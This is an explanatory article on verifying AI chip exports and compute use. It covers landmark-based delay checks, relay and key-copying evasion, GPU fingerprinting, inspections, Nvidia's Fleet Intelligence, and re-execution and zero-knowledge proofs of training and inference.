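The main proposals for locating AI chips rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which holds even if hackers find flaws in software or silicon. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. A quick reply proves that whatever produced it is near the server.

False signals can make a chip calculate the wrong position from satellite navigation, which otherwise looks simpler than measuring signal delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a working attack on satellite navigation that cost about $200 to build, and notes that the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

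### Distance bounding

Distance bounding uses reply time to prove that a key holder is no further away than a given distance. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced it in 1993. They had to account for the time it takes to sign a message, because light travels far in that time. If a verifier allows one millisecond for the signature, a cheat with a faster computer can use that time to answer from up to 150 km away.

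Brands and Chaum therefore kept the signature out of the timed part:

1. The prover chooses a string of secret random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them.
2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts its clock. The prover compares it with its next secret bit and immediately replies 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The two repeat this many times.
3. The prover reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

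An accomplice closer to the verifier doesn't know the secret bits, so it has to guess each reply. The chance of guessing 20 in a row correctly is about one in a million.

Proposals for AI chips can be cruder, because they need to tell countries apart and not rooms. In the scheme that IAPS describes, the chip does its signing while the clock runs:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a nonce and starts its clock.
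2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and returns it.
3. The landmark stops its clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark calculates how far away the chip could be, and other landmarks repeat the test.

The calculation is

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The owner can delay a reply, but the nonce stops the owner from sending one early, so the result is always a maximum distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply shows that a machine is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away.

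Each landmark's result is a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all the circles. An owner can enlarge a circle by adding delay but can't exclude the chip's true position from it. Systems that estimate a position from typical delays are easier to fool. IAPS cites an experiment in which attackers shifted an estimated position by up to 1,000 km just by adding delay, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

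The landmarks also need protection, since an attacker who controls one can report any delay it chooses. In another experiment that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. A verifier checking for smuggling into China would do better to put its landmarks outside China.

### Singapore is easy and Hanoi is hard

Suppose one of the company's chips in Malaysia replies to a landmark in Singapore in 6 ms:

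300,000 km/s × 0.006 s ÷ 2 = 900 km

Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the key that signed the reply is not in China. The regulator still can't tell whether the key is in Malaysia, because the circle also contains Singapore and much of Sumatra.

If a server in Singapore received a chip's reply within 13 ms, that would show the chip is not in Hainan. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the round trip to a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, takes at least 3 ms. That leaves about 10 ms for signing, queues and detours. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, so the chip can try again, and one fast reply is enough.

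Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. To show that it is not in China, a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the city within 0.9 ms, including the time it takes to sign. That might be possible if the landmark is in the same data centre, but probably not over the ordinary internet. IAPS gives a similar European example, in which a company runs a chip in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad but claims it is in Gdansk, Poland, about 100 km away.

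The distance limit also depends on the signal speed assumed. IAPS gives an example with a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka, using real network measurements. The signal takes 4.665 ms each way, so at the speed of light in fibre the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. From Shanghai the signal takes 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km and rules out very little. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's limit rises to 1,400 km, which reaches north-eastern China. An honest owner in Tokyo would fail a test based on that speed unless the regulator added a closer landmark.

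The stricter speed is safer because a radio or laser link can carry signals faster than fibre. However, IAPS expects the check would then often fail for chips whose location was reported truthfully, perhaps in more than half of cases. It suggests several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, most of them near restricted countries.

Alpay and Alpay measured how much nearby landmarks help in locating a server. They rented an Nvidia B200 and timed its server from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices. One of the 169 devices that responded reported an impossibly short time, probably because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the data centre the provider named. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 ms, which limits the distance to 79 km in fibre or about 118 km in a vacuum. For another server, with no device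 so close, the result was accurate only to 270 km. In both cases they timed replies from the server's network port, not the GPU, so a dishonest provider could have kept the GPU somewhere else.

### Relays, and why jitter helps them

The company could ship its chips to Hainan and leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur. When a landmark sends a challenge, the computer forwards it to Hainan and passes back the chip's signature. The signature is valid, so only the delay can reveal this relay attack. Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, and the round trip through fibre adds about 19 ms, so the relay would miss a 13 ms deadline.

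The relay would succeed if the regulator loosened the deadline to allow for jitter, the variation in delay from one message to the next. Suppose honest chips in Kuala Lumpur usually reply in 5 ms but occasionally take 40 ms. To avoid ever rejecting an honest reply, the regulator would have to accept any reply that arrives within 40 ms, and the relay would easily meet that deadline.

Routes and delays on the ordinary internet vary a great deal. IAPS found that a message from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart, could travel 11,050 km, and that a reply took as long between Seoul and Shanghai as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. An attacker can avoid such detours by leasing dark fibre, which is unused cable. One line could carry the challenges for thousands of chips, and IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800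 and $117,000 a month.

For Malaysia, the regulator can set the deadline by geography and let chips retry, so jitter is mainly a nuisance to honest owners. It becomes a serious problem near a border, where the deadline is very short. It also matters if a missed deadline stops the chip from working, because an honest owner then loses computing time whenever jitter causes a miss.

### A radio inside the chip package

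*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes to reduce jitter by taking the owner's equipment out of the path. Each GPU package would contain a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a circuit that can halt the chip. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each approved site. The challenge would reach the chip by radio, bypassing the server's operating system and network card, which the owner controls.

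They estimate the longest relay that an attacker could hide as

d = c_f × (T − T_min) ÷ 2

Here c_f is the speed of light in fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, T is the longest reply time that the verifier accepts, and T_min is the fastest honest reply. They set T so that 99.9 per cent of honest replies pass. In their simulations the gap between T and T_min was 2.60 ms, so

d = 200 × 2.60 ÷ 2 = 260 km

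An attacker whose radio link carried signals at the full speed of light could hide a move of up to 390 km. Either distance is too short for a move from Kuala Lumpur to China but long enough for one from Hanoi.

The design uses a low-latency version of 5G. Most public networks run a broadband version, which Rajaraman and colleagues call default 5G, and it does much worse.

| | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
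|---|---|---|
| Median reply time | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Longest accepted reply (T) | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Gap between T and the fastest reply | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Longest hidden relay, by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Shortest simulated relay that failed every time | 2,000 km | 300 km |

The last two rows differ because the formula assumes that every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one. That assumption makes little difference for 5G CATS, where the verifier already rejected 99 per cent of relayed replies at 250 km and rejected all of them at 300 km.

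For default 5G, the fastest honest time comes from only two unusually quick replies out of 20,000, and a typical reply is much slower. It takes 40 ms, which leaves about 16 ms to spare, or 1,600 km of fibre. In the simulation, the verifier rejected about half the relayed replies at 1,500 km.

The formula also assumes that a relay's delay adds to the total, but under default 5G it often doesn't, because the chip can transmit only once every 10 ms. A relayed reply that arrives a few milliseconds late is often sent in the same slot as a direct one, so a relay of 750 km added less than 1 ms to the median time. At 1,000 km, the verifier rejected only 0.4 per cent of relayed replies.

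A verifier can do better than the formula suggests by watching a chip for longer. Rajaraman and colleagues tested a rule that flags any chip with nine or more late replies in its last 1,000. It flagged 14 of 20 chips behind a 50 km relay, all 20 behind a 100 km relay, and none of the 20 honest chips. However, they had set the deadline using the same replies, and 20 honest chips are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate.

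In the same work, Rajaraman and colleagues found a problem with PowerCATS, an earlier design that times signals over the power line. As they describe it, a PowerCATS chip that fails a check loses the key it needs to start up. Applied to their own simulated replies, that rule would have permanently disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. They replaced the rule with short leases, which let a chip that passes keep computing for a limited time and pause a chip that fails until it next passes.

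All these results come from simulations of an unloaded cell containing one chip, in clear view of a base station 300 m away. In a real data centre, thousands of chips might share a cell. But the simulator also lacked two features that should make replies faster, so Rajaraman and colleagues do not claim that a real cell would do better or worse. The carrier's settings also matter, because time slots four times as long would let an attacker hide 973 km of distance.

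The design also needs a new tamper-resistant chip package and a carrier that the owner does not control, but in a treaty between states, the inspected state might license the carrier. Rajaraman and colleagues also leave open how a verifier could measure the honest delay at a site without the owner interfering. An owner who slowed every reply during that measurement would get a looser deadline afterwards.

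### A key is not a chip

Every protocol so far proves the position of a private key. If the company copies a chip's key to a small computer in Singapore, it can ship the chip to China while the computer stays behind and passes every check. More precise timing does not help, because the computer is in Singapore. Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors, so this is a realistic threat from a well-equipped owner.

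*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences instead. The method relies on such differences, as a physically unclonable function does, but needs only software to measure them. A program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. That order varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

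A single fingerprint would be as easy to copy as a key, so the program takes a seed, a number that changes the race. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many secret seeds and store the results. Later, a landmark would send an unused seed, compare the returned fingerprint with the stored one, and time the reply.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs for each. They used eight of the ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time using one run, and every time using the better match of two.

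That result is promising for identification, but the test always picked the closest match among 24 known chips, so it didn't measure how often a verifier would mistake an unknown chip for a registered one. Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to test many more GPUs and check whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. They also need to show that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses.

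Combining the fingerprint with timing is harder still. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who speeds up the program by 1 per cent, for example by running the chip slightly faster, saves 29 ms, enough to hide a relay of 2,900 km through fibre. To exclude Hainan from Singapore, the regulator would have to know the honest running time to within less than half a per cent. Tee and Happel recognise this problem in general terms, but tested only identification, not location.

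Registration could also be slow. A regulator that wanted a fresh seed every day for five years, with eight stored runs for each seed, would need to run the program on every chip for almost 12 hours before sale. Checking less often would shorten this.

Alpay and Alpay also fingerprint GPUs, by measuring how long each part of the chip takes to reach memory. Their method told two chips apart without error, but the chips were different models. They argue that a fingerprint prevents relays because a substitute machine can't reproduce it. This would be true if the timed reply contained the fingerprint. In their experiment, they measured the fingerprint and the signal delay separately, then hashed both into one record. The hash doesn't show that the GPU was in the server whose network port they timed.

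For now, fingerprints seem more useful as a second check on identity than as a replacement for the key. A regulator could time a signed reply to locate the key, then request a fingerprint without a tight deadline to check that the registered chip still exists and works. An owner who had moved the chip could still relay the fingerprint, but would have to keep the chip connected and available.

### Delay checks and inspections

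Unlike a remote server, an inspector can see and touch a chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares inspection and remote location checks with other methods that the United States could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness rating | Access needed | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Show replicas with copied labels |
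| Remote video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup | Send synthetic video |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Send a replica or swap serial numbers |
| Delay check | High | Not invasive | Relay the challenge or copy the key |

These ratings are the judgement of two researchers, one of whom works at IAPS. The high rating for delay checks is reasonable if the adversary is an ordinary smuggler, who would need special equipment or leased fibre to evade them. It would be too high if the adversary is a state that can extract keys.

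Avellar and Grunewald recommend running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, similarly rated delay checks together with physical inspection as the most feasible combination.

Delay checks are also cheap. IAPS estimated that setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, citing IAPS, give much higher figures of up to $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the higher figures are small compared with the value of the chips.

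A 2026 case shows how inspections can fail. US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* puts the value of the diverted servers at around $2.5 billion. The indictment alone does not prove these allegations.

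A delay check would have caught replicas like these, because an empty server can't sign a nonce. The inspectors could have run the same check on the spot by picking a server, switching it on and sending it a nonce. Avellar and Grunewald suggest this kind of attestation as a stronger test than reading serial numbers. The inspectors would have to unplug the network cable or time the reply closely, because a replica with a working network card could otherwise relay the nonce to the real server in China.

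Random return requests avoid some of these problems by bringing the chip to the inspector. The Commerce Department would name a few serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If the company had moved 2,000 of its 10,000 chips to China and the department asked for 15 at random, the chance that all 15 were still in Malaysia would be 0.8^15, or about 3.5 per cent. Data centres already replace broken GPUs, about 0.45 per cent a year in one study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, so the extra work would be modest. Embassy staff would still need to recognise replicas and swapped labels.

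### Chips that are off, in transit or rented out

Avellar and Grunewald point out that a delay check works only once a chip is installed and connected. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, so a smuggler could send it straight to China without ever connecting it to a landmark. The regulator would get no response, but it would also get none from a legitimate chip that is switched off or waiting for installation.

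A registry of every exported chip would make that silence more informative. The regulator could set a deadline for each chip's first reply and investigate any chip that missed it. In late 2026, Nvidia servers turned up in a Shanghai data centre, and their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Requiring a first reply from Malaysia might have raised an alarm within weeks, but it would not have stopped the shipment or brought the servers back.

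The checks also have to continue after a chip first passes, because a smuggler can move it later. If the regulator lets chips go a month without replying, on the assumption that they are under maintenance, a smuggler has a month to move them before anyone investigates. A shorter limit would catch smugglers sooner but raise more false alarms about broken or idle machines.

No location check can show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every reply will correctly show that the chips are outside China. A separate US Commerce Department rule on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). To enforce it, the department needs customer information that cloud companies hold and that landmarks can't provide.

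### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that can help locate chips. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on their servers. The agent sends data on each GPU's power use, temperature, performance and faults to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and it also helps check that the firmware is genuine (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026.

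According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence mainly as a tool for managing data centres, but its agent also gathers the locations of individual chips. The site also reported that Nvidia had developed software to estimate location from network delay. Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar method that measures delays to servers run by Nvidia, and they say someone had already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

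The agent runs on a computer that the customer controls. Nvidia publishes the agent's code, which lets customers confirm that it is not spying on them but also makes it easier to write a fake version. Rajaraman and colleagues object that an operator can disable or remove the agent.

The location check can still work with a dishonest agent if the GPU itself signs a fresh nonce and Nvidia's server times the reply. The agent can then delay the answer but can't make the GPU seem closer. If the agent instead measures the delay and reports it, the operator can change the number. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will check locations during audits.

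Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers until November 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, then reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader export-control compliance programme, which will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that customers can use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls within the Commerce Department.

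The new requirement makes it harder for a neocloud to stay out of the system unnoticed. But the agent still runs on the customer's own servers, and the requirement does not cover buyers who aren't neoclouds. A smuggler who buys through a shell company and never installs the agent would be as hard to detect as before, unless Nvidia compares its sales records with the chips that report.

As of early December 2026, Nvidia had not given a starting date for the requirement, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that the company had not disclosed any penalty for refusing. The requirement is a supplier's condition, not a law, but the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on exported chips.

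Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's own cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands, so the tool covers only a small part of the chips in use. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

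## How can a developer prove what its chips computed?

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is computing. Once the company's 10,000 chips have run long enough that they could have exceeded the limit of 10^26 operations, the company has to account for their work. Suppose it says that its largest training run used 10^25 operations, which would take the whole cluster about 29 days, but it doesn't want to hand over the model or the data.

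### Committing to the training record

Each step of training measures the model's errors on a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly. The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and anything else needed to resume training from that point. The checkpoints, the data and its order, the code, the settings and the random seeds form a record of the run.

The company can commit to this record with a Merkle tree. It hashes each checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. It sends only the root to the regulator. If the regulator later asks for one checkpoint out of 30,000, the company sends that checkpoint and 15 hashes from the tree. The regulator uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the one it received earlier. The same method works for the training data and the final weights.

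The company has to commit to its record during training, because if it sent a single root afterwards, it could have invented the whole record. If it sends a new root every hour, it can't replace last week's data once it learns what the regulator will ask about. A commitment doesn't show that the record was true, so the regulator also has to test the record.

### Repeating random segments

Re-execution means repeating part of the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded result:

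1. The company commits to checkpoints that divide the run into 30,000 segments of about 83 seconds each.
2. The regulator chooses some segments at random.
3. The company supplies the starting checkpoint, data and code for each chosen segment, and the regulator checks them against the commitments.
4. A trusted computer trains from the starting checkpoint and compares its result with the next checkpoint in the record.

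If a fraction σ of the segments is false and the regulator checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

If 1 per cent of the segments were fraudulent, checking 300 of them would expose the fraud about 95 per cent of the time, as with the spot checks of records described earlier. The number of checks doesn't depend on the length of the run. Here 300 segments are 1 per cent of the run, or 10^23 operations, which 1,000 chips could repeat in about three days.

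The regulator must choose which segments to check after the company has committed, or the company could falsify only the segments that won't be checked. Sampling is also much weaker against brief violations. One hour of forbidden training takes up about 43 segments, and 300 checks would find at least one of them only about 35 per cent of the time. If the company replaced its model with a different one between two checkpoints, only one segment would be false, and the checks would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

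Storage limits how short the segments can be. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a checkpoint might take up 1 TB, so 30,000 checkpoints would take up 30,000 TB. The company could keep every tenth checkpoint and only the hashes of the rest, then recompute a missing checkpoint when the regulator asks for it. For 300 requests, it would have to repeat about 4.5 per cent of the run. But each recomputed checkpoint would have to match its hash exactly.

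### Why two honest computers disagree

An exact match is hard to achieve because computers round their results, which can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. GPUs split long sums among many processing units, and different chips and software versions split them differently.

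The regulator can therefore accept any result within a set tolerance, but the right tolerance depends on the software settings. Song (2026) tested this in *FlashProve-Next* on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. By default, the software library PyTorch can store the partial results of some long sums in 16 bits. In two types of layer, this put 2,268 of 3,024 results outside the tolerance, some by a factor of about 31. With 32-bit partial sums, none of about 249,000 checks failed.

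Alternatively, the regulator can require software that always adds numbers in the same order. This allows exact comparison but takes longer. Song reports that Verde, one such system, slows a model on a single GPU by 58 to 98 per cent.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2021 and called it proof-of-learning. They wanted to settle disputes over who owned a model, reasoning that a thief would have the final weights but no record of their training. Their verifier repeated the training segments in which the weights changed most and accepted results that matched the record within a tolerance. Checking those segments would also expose a sudden switch to another model. The researchers argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model.

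In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues produced forgeries with less computation by making small changes to the training data so that invented segments would pass. In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the original team, published attacks that needed even less computation and worked against more versions of the check.

One of their attacks exploits the verifier's tolerance, δ, which is the largest distance allowed between a repeated checkpoint and the recorded one. The forger draws a straight line from random starting weights to the stolen weights and places checkpoints along it, each slightly less than δ from the last. The forger then declares an extremely small learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights hardly move, so the result is still within δ of the next checkpoint. If the stolen weights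 are 1,000 δ from the start, the forger needs just over 1,000 checkpoints and almost no training. In another attack, the forger gives the verifier a few large, genuine updates to check and fakes the others.

A regulator that rejects absurd learning rates could still be fooled by a forger who finds settings that look normal. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed stronger tests in 2023 as part of proof-of-training-data, which aims to show which data produced a model. The developer has to fix its random seed in advance, so it can't choose starting weights or a data order that suits a forgery. The verifier also checks for the temporary improvement a model shows on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint doesn't show this improvement on the data claimed for its segment of training, the developer probably didn't train on that data.

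These tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning published by then, but they may miss new ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, still lists as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool partial re-execution.

### A computer that both sides trust

Whoever repeats a segment needs the weights and the data. The company won't send these to the regulator's computer, where someone could copy them, and the regulator won't accept a result from the company's computer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose a data centre that all parties trust, but they call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides secure physically. These clusters can be small because they repeat only a sample of the work, though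 each needs enough memory for the model.

Verde avoids the need for a shared data centre by having several parties run the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where the runs diverge and repeats only that step. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this works if at least one party is honest. But every party needs a copy of the model and data, so Verde doesn't suit a company that wants to keep them secret.

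The company could also rerun the segments inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that records intermediate results and later reruns random pieces of the training in a TEE. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, stored 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 training examples. With this approach, the regulator would depend on hardware that the company might be able to break into.

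### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company does the work on its own machines and the regulator can check the result without seeing the weights or data. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the statement to prove as

C(x, w) = y

Here C is the computation, x the public input, y the public output and w the secret, such as the weights. The regulator learns that the company knows a w for which C, run on x and w, outputs y, but learns nothing else about w. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often use "zero-knowledge" loosely for proofs that are merely short. A short proof may still leak secrets, so a company should check that its proof system hides them.

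#### Arithmetic that wraps around

The company first rewrites the computation as additions and multiplications over a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime and results wrap around at *p*. If *p* were 13, 9 + 8 would equal 4. This arithmetic is exact, so the regulator doesn't need to allow for rounding errors. It also makes false claims easy to detect. Two different polynomials of low degree have the same value at very few points, so a false polynomial will almost never match the true one at a point the regulator picks at random.

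#### Sumcheck for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a sum of products. Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the inputs are 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the company claims that

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 7 + 4 × 8 = 70

In a real model the sum could have thousands of terms, and checking it directly would reveal the weights. The sumcheck protocol replaces the direct check with a few short rounds. It labels the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and represents the weights with the formula a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y and the inputs with b(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y.

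1. The company adds up a × b over both values of y, leaves x as a variable, and sends the result, g(x) = 17 + 28x + 8x². The regulator checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 53 = 70.
2. The regulator picks a random x, say 3. The company must now defend the value g(3) = 173.
3. The company sends h(y) = 77 + 18y + y², which is a × b with x set to 3. The regulator checks that h(0) + h(1) = 77 + 96 = 173.
4. The regulator picks a random y, say 5, and calculates h(5) = 192. It then checks this against the formulas themselves: a(3, 5) × b(3, 5) = 12 × 16 = 192.

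To claim 71, the company would have had to send a false polynomial in the first step. A false polynomial of this degree can agree with the true one for at most two values of x. With a *p* of about 2^64, a random x will almost certainly be some other value, so the company would have to defend another false claim in the next round. A sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds, since each round halves the number of terms.

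#### Commitments to weights

The last step fails if the company can make up a convenient value for a(3, 5). The company must therefore commit to its weights beforehand, using a commitment that lets it prove the formula's value at any point without revealing the individual weights. To make the proof zero-knowledge, it also masks the values it sends.

The company can reuse this commitment as long as the weights stay the same. In tests by Xia and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving values from the committed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input was 64 or 2,048 tokens long.

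#### Lookup arguments for everything else

Between matrix multiplications, a network applies non-linear functions that are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. The two sides instead agree on a table that lists every valid pair of input and output. A lookup argument proves that every pair the company used is in the table. A common version, LogUp, checks that

sum of 1 ÷ (λ − fᵢ) = sum of mⱼ ÷ (λ − tⱼ)

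Each fᵢ is a pair that the company used, encoded as one number. Each tⱼ is a row of the table, mⱼ is the number of times the company used that row, and λ is a random number. A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction to the left side that has no match on the right, so the two sides differ for almost every λ.

The company links these pieces by proving that each layer's input is the previous layer's output. In a method called Fiat–Shamir, the company derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the regulator doesn't have to be online to pick them. This produces a complete proof that anyone can check later.

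### From one answer to a training run

Inference means running a finished model, and a proof of it covers one or more forward passes through the network. A proof of training must also cover how each step sends error signals backward and changes the weights, and it must show that each step started from the weights the previous step produced. It also has to account for every intermediate value, which takes a lot of memory.

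Ordinary training changes all the weights at every step, so the company can't reuse one commitment to them. Researchers have therefore concentrated on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to it and leaving the original weights unchanged. Proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model still uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on an 80 GB chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. ZKAudit, an earlier system that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, proves full training, but for much smaller image and recommendation models.

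zkLLMPoT avoids proving the steps. It shows that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses, so its cost doesn't grow with the length of training. This could help a regulator check a model's test results, but it doesn't show how many operations or which data produced the model.

### What proofs cost in late 2026

Two papers from November 2026 give recent figures for the resources these proofs require. Xia and colleagues measured the VeriLoRA and DeepProve figures, estimated the zkLLM figure from one of the model's 32 layers, and took the zkLLMPoT figures from that system's developers. The FlashProve-Next figures come from Song and exclude preparation.

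| What the proof covers | System | Parameters | Hardware | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | 7 billion | One Nvidia A100 | About 25 minutes | Near zero |
| Inference, 1,024 tokens | DeepProve | 0.27 billion | One A100 | 21 minutes | 5 seconds |
| One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | VeriLoRA | 7 billion | One A100 | 4.2 minutes | 40 seconds |
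| One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One A100 | 5.5 minutes | 47 seconds |
| Score of a checkpoint, 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | One A100 | 2.2 minutes | Under 0.5 seconds |
| 153 random samples of one answer | FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | One Nvidia RTX 6000D | 7.5 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 6 random samples of one answer | FlashProve-Next | 4 billion | One RTX 6000D | 2.7 minutes | 7 seconds |

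The systems prove different things at different levels of security, so the rows aren't a ranking. Some newer systems may be much faster. Attestable, a vendor, claims in a blog post to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. According to Song, FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter model, and proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt.

Proving training is further from practical use. VeriLoRA's developers reported that proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and Xia and colleagues measured a factor of about 11,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. If proving full training took 1,000 times as long as the training itself, the company's cluster would need about 80 years to prove its 29-day run.

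Sampling could reduce this. Xia and colleagues suggest that developers commit to every step but prove only a random selection. Proving 300 of the 30,000 segments would still take ten times as much computation as the run. If each segment were a single training step of about eight seconds, there would be 300,000 of them, and proving 300 would take about as much computation as the run. But the developer would then have to commit ten times as often, and researchers don't yet know how far they can reduce the overhead of such frequent commitments.

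The software also needs checking, because sumcheck can't protect a regulator if the program leaves out the last step. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified for speed tests, the code didn't tie the weights to the statement it proved, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights.

### The integer model and the deployed model

Developers run their models with floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions but need rounding. Most proof systems first convert a model's weights and intermediate values to integers, because they compute in a finite field, which contains only whole numbers. This conversion produces a slightly different model. In one system that Song describes, the integer version chose the same next token as the floating-point version only about 85 per cent of the time.

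A proof about the integer version shows what that version would have output. The deployed model may have produced a different output, and then an honest developer can't prove the real one. A failed proof can also leak information, because whether a proof fails depends on the model's hidden calculations.

FlashProve-Next keeps the floating-point model. The provider commits to the weights in the format it uses and to a maximum rounding error for each kind of operation. Software records the inputs and outputs of each operation while the model runs normally. After the answer is complete, the provider commits to this record and proves a random sample of the recorded operations. Each proof calculates a reference result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within the permitted error. Because each check starts from recorded values, rounding errors don't build up from layer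 to layer.

In Song's tests on five models, these limits rejected none of about 1.85 million honest blocks of computation. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 attempts to cheat, including skipped layers and weights compressed to 4 bits.

The guarantee is loose at the default settings, where a provider could skip just under half of the computation behind every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and multiply the overhead by about 6.6.

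If a regulator picked the samples itself, five would catch a half-false answer 97 per cent of the time. Song's default needs more, 105 in each of three groups, because a hash of the committed record picks them. A cheating provider could keep altering the record until the hash picked only honest parts, and the design assumes the provider could try this up to 2^64 times. The faster version in the table uses 153 samples and a random number from outside, which gives the provider fewer chances to retry.

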